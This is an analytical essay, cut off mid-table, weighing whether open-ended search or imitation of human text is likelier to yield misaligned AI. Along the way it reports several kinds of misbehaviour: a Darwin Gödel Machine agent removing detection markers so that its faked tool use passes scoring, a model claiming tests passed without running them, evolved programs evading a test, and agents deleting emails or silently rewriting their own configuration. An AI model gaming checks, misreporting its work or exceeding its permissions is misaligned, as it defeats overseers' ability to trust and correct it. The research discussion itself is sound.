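# Open-ended search or imitation: which way of training AI is likelier to produce misaligned agents?

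## The two ways of training, and Clune's warning about his own

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers disagree about which training methods are more likely to produce misaligned agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and would not accept.

In imitation-based pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of mostly human writing. Open-ended search uses evolutionary or other algorithms to keep producing new and varied solutions or agents without a fixed final goal. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, has argued since 2019 that an open-ended process may be the fastest route to general AI (roughly, AI at least as smart as humans). He also considers this route unusually dangerous. Other researchers hold that models trained on human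 writing are safer because they take on human-like dispositions. Most current systems go through pretraining and then further training by reward, so a finding about a finished system is hard to interpret without knowing which part of the training produced the behaviour.

### Prediction, reward and search

Pretraining starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

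L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and xₜ for the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the token adds 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred, it adds 4.6. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answer, as Clune points out in the lecture slides *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. The loss measures only how well the model predicts what people wrote, and it has no term for what happens when somebody acts on the output.

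Outcome-based reinforcement learning is further training in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the result, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts need not resemble what a human would have done. One typical failure is reward hacking, where the model scores well on the measure used in training without doing what that measure was meant to capture. Another is reward-seeking, where the model acts to satisfy whatever grades its behaviour, even against the wishes of users or developers.

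A project in Clune's slides shows how the stages fit together. Researchers wanted to train an agent to play the video game Minecraft, using about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing it. The videos did not record which keys the players pressed, so the team trained one network to infer the key presses and a second network to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the imitating agent to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a human player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. An agent that starts from random behaviour almost never completes a sequence that long, but the imitating agent already behaved sensibly enough that the reward could strengthen some of what it did.

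Open-ended search relies less on a single score. Novelty search, an early method by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, ignores reward and keeps the agents whose behaviour differs most from anything in its archive. It solves some mazes that reward-driven search cannot, because the way out may first lead away from the exit. Quality diversity, a later family of methods, adds competition within groups of similar agents. For instance, an algorithm might group robots by height and weight and keep the fastest walker in each group. If a mutated copy of a short robot turns out tall and walks faster than the tall group's champion, it takes the champion's place. Clune and others call this goal switching.

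### An algorithm that makes general AI

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, built a research programme on these ideas. Clune wrote that most of the field was following a "manual" approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually assemble them. Clune thought this approach might produce general AI first, but expected the assembly to be extraordinarily difficult because dozens or hundreds of parts would interact in ways that would be hard to debug. The field had also been moving from hand-designed parts to learned ones. In computer vision, for example, networks that learned the whole task overtook hand-designed detectors for edges and textures in about 2012. Clune proposed to complete this trend with an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn by itself how to produce general AI.

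The programme has three pillars. The first is to let an algorithm search for a neural network's architecture, meaning the way its parts connect. By 2019, architectures found this way had beaten human designs on standard image benchmarks. The second is to learn the learning algorithm. An outer loop of training adjusts a network until it becomes good at learning new tasks, much as evolution slowly produced animal brains that learn quickly. The third is to generate the environments in which agents learn, including the reward that defines success in each. Clune thought this pillar was the hardest and least studied.

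Why not simply reward intelligence directly? Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman: nobody could breed bacteria into humans by selecting the ones with the best scores on IQ tests, because every bacterium scores zero. Worse, a measure can reward steps that lead to a dead end. Clune's preferred alternative is to let challenges and solutions multiply together, as gazelles created an opening for cheetahs and cheetahs for the microbes that live inside them. General intelligence would then turn up as the solution to some challenge along the way. (The two ideas are separable. An AI-GA could aim at one fixed target and stop there, and an open-ended algorithm could turn out new music forever without approaching general AI.)

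Evolution is also the main argument that the approach can work. Clune calls Darwinian evolution an existence proof because a simple algorithm, given the right conditions, went from the first replicators to the human mind. But evolution had a planet and billions of years, so its success gives little indication of the resources the approach would need. Clune leaves open whether anyone can extract evolution's main ingredients efficiently enough to beat the manual approach. He thought it more likely than not that they could, but was highly uncertain.

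### POET, the walkers and their obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) made the first attempt at the environment pillar in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. The agent is a two-legged figure in a two-dimensional world, and a small neural network moves its hips and knees. In each obstacle course, a few numbers set the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the size and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. The figure earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining, and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved when the figure reaches the end with at least 230 points.

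POET begins with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeats three operations:

- It changes the numbers of existing courses at random to make new ones. Only courses whose walker already scores 200 or more may have offspring, and the algorithm throws out any new course on which the walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
- It trains each walker on its own course.
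- It tries walkers on one another's courses, and where a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The researchers then trained new walkers directly on three of the hardest courses, five times each, with the same optimizer. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's own walkers passed 230 on all three. The new walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze at the first serious obstacle, since standing still avoids the 100-point penalty. A curriculum that gradually raised the difficulty to the level of these courses could not match POET either. Much of POET's success came from moving walkers between courses. Heaven (2021), in *Getting AI to create itself*, describes walkers that shuffled half-kneeling on flat ground because it was good enough. They stopped only after obstacles on other courses had forced them to find a better gait, which they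 then brought back to flat ground.

The frozen walkers are closer to the opposite of reward hacking. Crossing the gap would have earned far more points, so the score was sound. The open-ended process reached the maximum score and direct training did not. POET therefore gives no support to the idea that search itself produces bad behaviour. It gives little support to the contrary idea either, because networks with fewer than 3,000 weights, whose only task is to walk to the right, are too simple to have goals in any interesting sense. POET's worlds were also narrow, since it could widen a gap but could not invent a door or a game of chess. Wang, Lehman, Rawal and colleagues (2020) conceded in *Enhanced POET* that the original still struggled to balance creativity against optimization.

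It is tempting to call all this artificial evolution. Clune objects to the label, and says that people keep using it in spite of him. The outer loop of an AI-GA can be an evolutionary algorithm, but it can equally follow gradients, the direction in which a small change of the weights most improves the score. (He also worried that colleagues who had written off evolutionary methods would write off his idea with them.) Even in POET the difference is slight. Its optimizer, evolution strategies, adds random noise to a walker's weights 512 times, scores each variant, and moves the weights toward the variants that did well:

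θ ← θ + (α / nσ) Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in variant i, E is the score, n is the number of variants, σ is the size of the noise and α is the size of the step. The sum estimates a gradient, and Wang and colleagues expected that other reinforcement learning algorithms could replace this method.

An outer loop that selects learners by their performance may produce one whose goals differ from the objective it was selected on, which researchers call inner misalignment. This can happen whether the outer loop uses evolution or gradients. The choice of optimizer seems to matter less than what the process rewards and how much of the agent it determines.

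### The warning

Clune's 2019 paper devotes a section to the dangers of its own proposal. The first is a runaway process, since an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start one that ends in intelligence superior to ours. Clune thought an AI-GA might do nothing of interest for a long time, then improve rapidly once somebody added the last missing ingredient to a computation that was already large enough, whereas many researchers expected progress to be slow and predictable. The scientist who started the experiment might learn only afterwards that it had worked. Clune considered this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but he did not rule out a sudden jump.

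He also thought that the resulting AI's values were less likely to match human values, because someone who sets up such a process controls less of the outcome than someone who builds a machine piece by piece. Competition could make this worse. If researchers imitated nature "red in tooth and claw", the surviving agents might be violent, jealous or deceptive because those traits helped them win. This could happen without anyone intending it, because AI systems routinely surprise researchers with the strategies they find, and an incentive can favour deception without its author noticing. If ruthless competition proved the faster way to general AI, or if people merely believed it was, some organizations would have a reason to use it despite these risks.

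The remaining worry about control is that an AI-GA would probably produce a very large black box, whereas engineers who assemble a system know roughly what each module is for. But Clune allows that ordinary neural networks were already so hard to interpret that the extra opacity might make no practical difference. He thinks what matters is how well people understand the system around the time it becomes very powerful. He also raises a separate ethical question about whether a process modelled on evolution might cause suffering in the simulated agents.

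In all of these comparisons, Clune sets AI-GAs against hand-built AI, not against models that imitate human text. The "mimic path" in his paper means copying the biology of the brain. He mentions text generation in the safety section only as an example, alongside Go and image recognition, of training that would never suddenly produce a sentient machine.

Clune's warning therefore supports the case for language models only in part. The argument from opacity mostly does not support it, because nobody assembles a pretrained model module by module either. The same is true of the part of the argument about values that rests on piece-by-piece control. The point about competition gives the most support, since it concerns what the training rewards, but for that reason it also applies to language models once developers train them further by rewarding outcomes.

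### Why Clune went on

In 2019, Clune gave three reasons for publicizing his line of research even though he had called it more dangerous. He thought new technology does more good than harm on balance, although this one might be an exception. He also thought society would be better prepared if it knew about the path and its risks. Finally, he argued that if this is the fastest way to general AI, somebody will take it, since he could think of few powerful technologies that humanity had chosen not to build once it could. He said that the decision to publish had been difficult and that very intelligent people disagreed with it.

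The question had become more practical by May 2026, when Recursive Superintelligence, a company Clune co-founded, came out of stealth. It had more than $650 million in funding, a valuation of $4.65 billion and fewer than 30 staff, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company predicts that the fastest path to superintelligence will be AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. Such AI includes self-evolving agents, which change their own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights based on their results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped create, is one example.

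Recursive's early work is less open-ended than the company's slogan. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), its system proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment, checks the result and chooses what to try next. The system set records on three benchmarks, two for training language models quickly or on a fixed budget and one for efficient graphics-chip code. Each run works toward a stated objective, so in the 2019 paper's terms it is closer to an algorithm with a fixed target than to an open-ended one. The system also uses search to improve the training of language models, which itself relies on imitation.

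Clune's *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* responds to people who ask how he can justify his work. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and create abundance, and he thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. He also believes that self-improving AI is inevitable, and concludes that people who care about safety should be among those who build it. Its inevitability has become easier to accept. By September 2026 leading laboratories were describing autonomous self-improvement as near, according to the headline of ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). But inevitability alone does not establish his conclusion, because one more well-funded company may only make the technology arrive sooner without making it safer.

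The essay adds an argument, absent from the 2019 paper, that open-ended methods can themselves serve safety. Clune points to three projects by himself and others now at Recursive. Rainbow Teaming generates varied prompts that make a model misbehave, and Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play also look for surprising abilities and weaknesses. Developers can then fix what the search finds. This is a good use of open-ended search, which is strong at finding what nobody thought to look for, and it works on a model however that model was trained. But testing models is different from breeding agents, and success at testing would not show that agents bred by search are safe. Clune promises that Recursive will put safety first and scale up its safety efforts as the technology grows more powerful, but he does not name a test that would make the company stop.

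### What GPT changed

Between the 2019 paper and the company, large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series changed what researchers expected an open-ended process to look like. In 2019 Clune left open how to keep generated environments relevant to human concerns. He accepted that the result might be an alien intelligence, and hoped that a truly general one could learn to communicate with us. He treated human data as an optional aid, suggesting that an environment generator with access to the internet might produce AI that understood people better.

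In May 2021, people still expected an alien result. Heaven wrote that month that an intelligence generated by AI might not be human-like at all. Jane Wang, a researcher at DeepMind, told him that open-endedness is "by definition, something that's unexpected" and so harder to control, which she found both exciting and scary.

By the time of his lecture slides, which cite work from 2024, Clune had made human data central to his method. Open-ended search needs a way to tell which new tasks are worth trying, and hand-written measures of novelty kept failing. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing new things will stare at television static, and one rewarded for new movements will twitch forever. Clune instead used GPT to judge which tasks are interesting, reasoning that models trained on internet text have learned what people find interesting. In a system called OMNI, GPT picks the next tasks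 for a learning agent, and in a simulated kitchen it also writes the code that checks whether the agent has succeeded.

This weakens the expectation that search must produce something alien, at least for systems of this kind, because a model of human taste now guides it. It does less to prevent the bad traits that competition might produce. The agent in the kitchen still learns by reward, and if GPT's code checks for the wrong thing, the agent will learn to do it. Clune's slides still list safety problems unique to open-ended algorithms.

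Not everyone has turned to human text. Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up valued at $5 billion, wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Clune's old objection to learning by self-play was that no amount of Go will teach an agent to write poetry or do science, because the world of the game never changes. Whether that objection applies to Ineffable will depend on the worlds the company builds.

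## Arguments from human evolution and from imitation

A year after proposing AI-generating algorithms, Clune and two coauthors examined more closely how such a search could go wrong. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including the unstated wish that nobody is harmed. Explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. Agent incentives are whatever the resulting agents pursue, if those agents can themselves learn.

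In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is usually based directly on the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. Even then, reward hacking is possible, as when a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt punctures its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt repeatedly. Open-ended search often has no incentive based directly on the objective, so the experimenter guesses which conditions might eventually lead to something valuable, sets them up and waits. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this role to regulating an economy, and they expect the indirectness to make the outcome harder to control.

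### Humans as the product of a search

The paper uses biological evolution as a case study, treating it as if somebody had run it to obtain beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which seems unrelated to that objective. The agents that emerged have their own incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, which led to survival and reproduction in the environment where they evolved but often fail to do so in the modern one. People use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

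Alignment researchers usually treat humanity's departure from evolution's objective as a warning, but Ecoffet and colleagues also see a good side to it. Evolution favoured reason because reason helped people reproduce, and people then used it to question their own desires and to pursue love, justice and creativity. A society bent only on reproduction would have discarded these as inefficient. They conclude that nearly everything of moral worth comes from departing from evolution's objective, and that it may even be desirable for artificial agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them.

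That conclusion is less comforting for the developers of an AI-GA, who would be in evolution's position. Humans approve of having departed from evolution's incentives, but they judge by values they acquired through that departure. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that a superintelligent system could in principle understand that making paperclips is trivial and carry on making them. Developers would need some reason to expect agents that outgrow their incentives to arrive at values like ours. Ecoffet and colleagues mention one possible reason, moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Philosophers have not settled whether moral realism is correct, but if it is, capable agents may be more likely to reason their way to the same judgments.

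People have also tried to steer what evolution produced, with mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and needed only 30 generations to produce tame foxes. Ecological interventions have gone much worse. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders could inspect their animals and choose parents for the trait they wanted, which nobody could do with toads breeding in the wild. It therefore matters a great deal whether someone keeps selecting among the products of an open-ended search before using them.

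Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take up the tension between creativity and control for agents built on language models. They use a formal definition of open-endedness. Let A(s) be what the system produces at time s, M(t) an observer's model of the system after watching it until time t, and L the observer's prediction error. The system is open-ended if it is both novel and learnable:

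- Novel: for every t < s there is a later time u at which E[L(M(t), A(u))] > E[L(M(t), A(s))].
- Learnable: for all t < s < u, E[L(M(s), A(u))] < E[L(M(t), A(u))].

An observer who stops watching will thus always find later products harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues infer that a safety check at one time cannot show that later products are safe, and that developers must keep updating their guidance. But the second condition, learnability, means that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting. The definition rules out one-time approval of such a system but leaves open whether continuous oversight could keep up. It also does not imply that later products will be worse. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for a failure of alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

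Its examples come from OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's computer. In one reported case, the agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost the instruction to ask first. In another, it scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These cases show agents changing while they run, but they provide little evidence about whether search produces worse goals than imitation, since the underlying models had learned from human text and the first agent deleted emails because it had lost an instruction.

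### From evolution to inner misalignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make an argument from human evolution that applies to ordinary training as well. Evolution selected our ancestors only for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of an individual's genes that the individual and its relatives pass on, yet it produced people who want many other things and use contraception. Gradient descent likewise adjusts inner parameters blindly until the outward behaviour scores well. They conclude that even an AI trained on exactly the right objective will probably end up with different goals that merely accompanied high scores during training. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky adds that such a mismatch occurred in human evolution, "the only case we know about".

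Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects the difference to appear at a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities begin to work far outside its training but its alignment does not. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares distinguishes two claims. The weaker claim, which hardly anyone denies, is that humans regularly trade genetic fitness off against other things. The stronger claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only the way humans care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

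Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, disputes the inference from human evolution to AI. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope points out that evolution never worked on human values directly. Genes set up a brain's learning process and reward circuitry, and each person then acquires values from experience. In a later essay, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope compares the genome to an AI's training code and the connections between neurons to its weights. Evolution could change only the genome, whereas gradient descent changes the weights directly.

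Evolution also could not have made people care about fitness as such. Selection needs differences between individuals, and no ancestral human could care about fitness more than another because none had the concept. Human values, by contrast, appear throughout a language model's training data. Modern people are also fresh learners who grew up with ice cream and contraception, rather than a trained system moved to new surroundings. They like ice cream because eating it activates their reward circuits. For Pope, the lesson for developers is simply not to reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this is not easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know.

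In 2022 Pope gave evolution about 4% of the weight in predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training, and human learning 60%. He later put more weight on results from machine learning. He does not claim that human learning produces perfect alignment. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a family member, so they are not aligned with their reward circuits. But Pope finds it reassuring that people's values still have a lot to do with what they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a future without them.

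Pope's reply greatly weakens the claim that evolution's failure must repeat itself, but it is not evidence that training works. That depends on how well developers know what they are rewarding. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that if every analogy with a different mechanism were worthless, most arguments from history would be worthless too. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* instead disputes that evolution failed, arguing that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure. That is true so far, but it does not settle what people will choose as their power grows.

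Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from evolution, but think the difference makes misalignment more likely. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that evolution had to fit everything into about 750 megabytes of DNA. That left no room for a complete guide to lying, so genes that built real friends were a compact way to build creatures that looked like good friends. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it has less need of this shortcut. Pope had partly answered this argument in 2023, saying that gradient descent also has a strong bias towards simple solutions. The disagreement is therefore about whether being friendly is the simplest way for a network to produce friendly text.

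*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dogs as a fairer comparison, because developers, like breeders, choose both the surroundings and the traits they reward. The essay is hopeful but notes that superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with better owners. It also describes chatbots that confirm users' delusions because their training rewarded pleasing the user. The developers chose this reward poorly even though they had full control over it.

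### Does Pope's reply cover open-ended search?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains humanity's sudden rise by a peculiarity of evolution, that death wipes out nearly everything a brain has learned. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, progress became roughly 100,000 times faster. Pope argues that repeating this would take an obviously dangerous design, in which a developer builds an inner learner whose objective makes no reference to human values, gives it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and lets it run unsupervised.

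Parts of Clune's programme resemble human evolution more than ordinary training does. Searching for architectures is the least worrying part, since Pope thinks architecture has little effect on values and expects training on human feedback to work on evolved designs. Learning the learning algorithm is closer to the human case. Pope doubts that anyone would give the inner loop billions of times more computation than the outer loop. One well-known method gave it 10 to 40 times more, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation. The huge disparity in human evolution explains the speed of humanity's rise, but goals can diverge without it if the outer loop influences them only indirectly.

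Pope's reply is least reassuring about systems that invent their own tasks and rewards. It relies mainly on developers choosing the data and rewards, and an open-ended process takes over that choice, though supervision can restore some of the protection. Pope considers AI that keeps refining its own training data riskier than AI that improves algorithms, because feedback loops could carry it away from human-compatible values, but he thinks the risk is manageable. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks's argument about selection, likewise gives its strongest warning about AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human control. Steven Byrnes, reviewing the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, traces part of it to different assumptions about autonomy and supervision, and is mostly pessimistic.

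### The case for imitation

Michael Cohen, a computer scientist, argues that a good enough imitator of humans would not do anything that no human would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes an idealized imitator with a guarantee of this kind. The imitator considers several plausible models of the human demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks the human what to do. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the human would be, and its requests for help become rare.

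An ordinary language model does not ask for help, and its guarantee is much weaker. Let D be the amount by which its expected loss over a whole answer exceeds the lowest possible loss. If people never do E, the probability q(E) that the model does it satisfies

q(E) ≤ 1 − e^(−D)

With D = 0.01, the limit is about 1%. But the excess adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has D = 10, and the limit rises to 99.995%, which is useless. A low average loss therefore cannot rule out misbehavior, though the model may still behave well. The bound also holds only for situations drawn from the same distribution as the training text. Cohen's argument therefore holds only if the imitator is accurate in the situations that matter, the people it imitates are worth imitating, and no later training rewards it for departing from them.

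In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Pope argue that a language model should learn basic human values before it becomes dangerously capable. They reason that these values cannot be very complicated, because nearly everyone learns them in childhood, and that they appear throughout the text that language models train on. Pope's essay from the same year adds that leading AI systems and brains both learn mostly by prediction with a little reinforcement, and that training on human text makes the systems even more human-like.

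This argument does not show that an AI that knows values will also have them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody has to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. The essay on selective breeding is far more optimistic, but it agrees that an AI may understand what developers want without acting on it, and relies on further training to make the AI act on that understanding.

Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* describes the pseudonymous writer Janus's simulator theory and contrasts it with the older idea of an AI as an agent with a built-in goal. On Janus's account, a model trained to predict text can continue the words of a saint or a swindler without being either. The goals belong to the character, which the prompt helps to determine. This removes one reason to expect a single hidden goal, but it makes safety depend on the character.

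*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argues that an accurate predictor with no bad goals of its own could still write what a misaligned AI would write. Suppose a user asks a very capable predictor for a brilliant paper from the future. The better the paper has to be, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it, and that AI might be misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues suggest prompts that point to human authors, but the predictor may still infer that an AI wrote the paper.

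### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the word "imitation" misleads people about what training demands. Someone who posts the product of two primes followed by the primes only has to multiply, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, a scientist writes down the result of an experiment after seeing it, while the model has to predict it. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a given person will make requires understanding that person. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. He concludes that because the model's task is different from being human and harder, it would be surprising if the model came to think as humans do.

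The examples refute the idea that human text limits a model to human ability, but they show less about the model's motives. One commenter objects that the essay's title makes a claim about what the trained model is, while the essay establishes only what the training task is. Another notes that nearly every task, including chess, can be done better than humans do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that people are predictors on the same level that AIs are, because human brains learn by predicting sensory input.

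Cohen and Yudkowsky could both be right. A predictor that imitates a decent character perfectly does what that character would do, however differently it thinks. To show that it is dangerous, Yudkowsky needs the further premise that its own way of thinking will at some point determine its behaviour instead. Belrose and Pope need to assume that learning to imitate the character also gives the predictor something like the character's motives, and that these survive later training. Training with rewards could reinforce the decent character, or it could teach the predictor to use its other abilities to get results that no character in the text would have pursued.

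## Experiments with evolving agents

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a prediction that experiments can begin to test. Like Clune, who feared that ruthless competition would breed deceptive agents, Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI systems that behave selfishly. The argument starts from three conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

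- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants leave more copies than others.

AI agents can meet all three conditions. Developers build many different agents, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that perform or sell well. Hendrycks adds that agents with weaker scruples will often outcompete others, because an agent willing to break the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that never breaks it. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this.

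Selection can quickly turn a rare trait into a common one. Suppose that a share p₀ of agents deceive, and that each of them leaves w times as many copies per generation as an honest agent. After n generations the share of deceivers is

pₙ = p₀wⁿ / (p₀wⁿ + 1 − p₀)

If 1% of agents deceive at the start and w is 1.65, deceivers make up about 11% of the population after five generations, 60% after ten and 95% after fifteen. Nobody has measured w, so 1.65 is only an illustration. By the same formula, developers could stop the spread by finding and removing 40% of the deceivers in every generation, because 1.65 × 0.6 is just below 1.

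The main objection to Hendrycks is that developers, unlike nature, choose what to copy. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dog breeding, which has produced many meek and obedient breeds. They argue that AI systems are still domesticated in the same way, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Developers also borrow ideas across product lines and redesign systems from scratch, which disrupts the slow build-up of small changes typical of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich do not think that domesticated AI is necessarily safe, since an army could select its AI systems for lethality.

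Their objection covers only natural selection. An AI might also seek power because power helps with almost any goal, regardless of how the AI got that goal. This argument is called instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

Hendrycks anticipated part of the objection, arguing that developers often choose what to copy based on what keeps them competitive, and that an agent that understands the selection criteria can hide its selfishness until it has passed the test. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion.

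Selection can produce programs that evade a test even when no agent is scheming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, describes an old experiment in which this happened. Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's inputs. In another case from the collection, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software had to fix a sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the evolved program returned an empty list.

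These programs had no motives. Random variation produced a way past the test, and selection kept it. Because no human text had shaped them, they are good evidence about search on its own, and they show how readily it exploits a faulty measure. They are too simple to show whether search gives agents lasting goals. Ofria's programs also copied themselves, so they were already close to what Boudry and Friederich call feral.

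### A population of coding agents

More recent experiments start from pretrained language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that update the model's weights from agents that update the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. A search that changes only the scaffold leaves the weights from the model's earlier training unchanged.

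The Darwin Gödel Machine is a search of this kind. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with an archive containing one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

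1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising children get another 140. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

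The researchers ran 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. The score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, rose from 20% for the first agent to 50% for the best. The agents built more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a task and pick the best one. The archive helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, yet their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A version without the archive, which always modified the latest working agent, did worse, as did a version in which the original agent made all the changes.

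The weights of the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen throughout, so the search did not change any dispositions the model had acquired from human text and later training. The search produced tools and procedures that a different model could use immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the best scaffold, compared with 19% in the original one.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But an appendix to their paper describes a clear case of reward hacking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reported using tools it had not used. For example, it would write that a program's tests had all passed without running them. The researchers gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the task of fixing this. The agent's code recorded real tool use with special markers, and the scoring program counted any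 of those markers in the model's own text as faked tool use.

Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Its lineage had tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another agent reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers used to detect faked tool use, despite an instruction not to change them. The scoring program therefore found no faked tool use, although the model still had the habit.

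It is unclear whether the agent was trying to cheat. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from it, and the comments in its edit describe a switch to a "structured format". Whatever the reason for the edit, keeping the scoring program from detecting what it checks for earns a high score, which makes the agent more likely to be selected as a parent. Much the same happened in Ofria's experiment, but this time a language model supplied the variations. Hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the scoring code, which suggests that the model sometimes used what it saw.

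Ordinary reinforcement learning also leads to reward hacking, so this case does not show that open-ended search makes it more likely. Testing that would require counting the hacks with and without an archive. Zhang and colleagues had versions of both kinds but compared their coding scores instead.

### Bidders that rewrite their strategy

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied direct competition between agents. This is closer to what Hendrycks had in mind than the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents never deal with one another. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limitations, and its only goal is to win. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only the bidders' statements, and an auditor, who can also see the profiles and counts the deceptive claims. After a session, the agent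 reads what both sides said, reflects on why it won or lost, and rewrites its strategy, which is part of its instructions.

The table gives the results for six models that had no explicit permission to deceive, before and after the rewrite.

| Model | Bids won | Sessions with a falsehood | Deceptive claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
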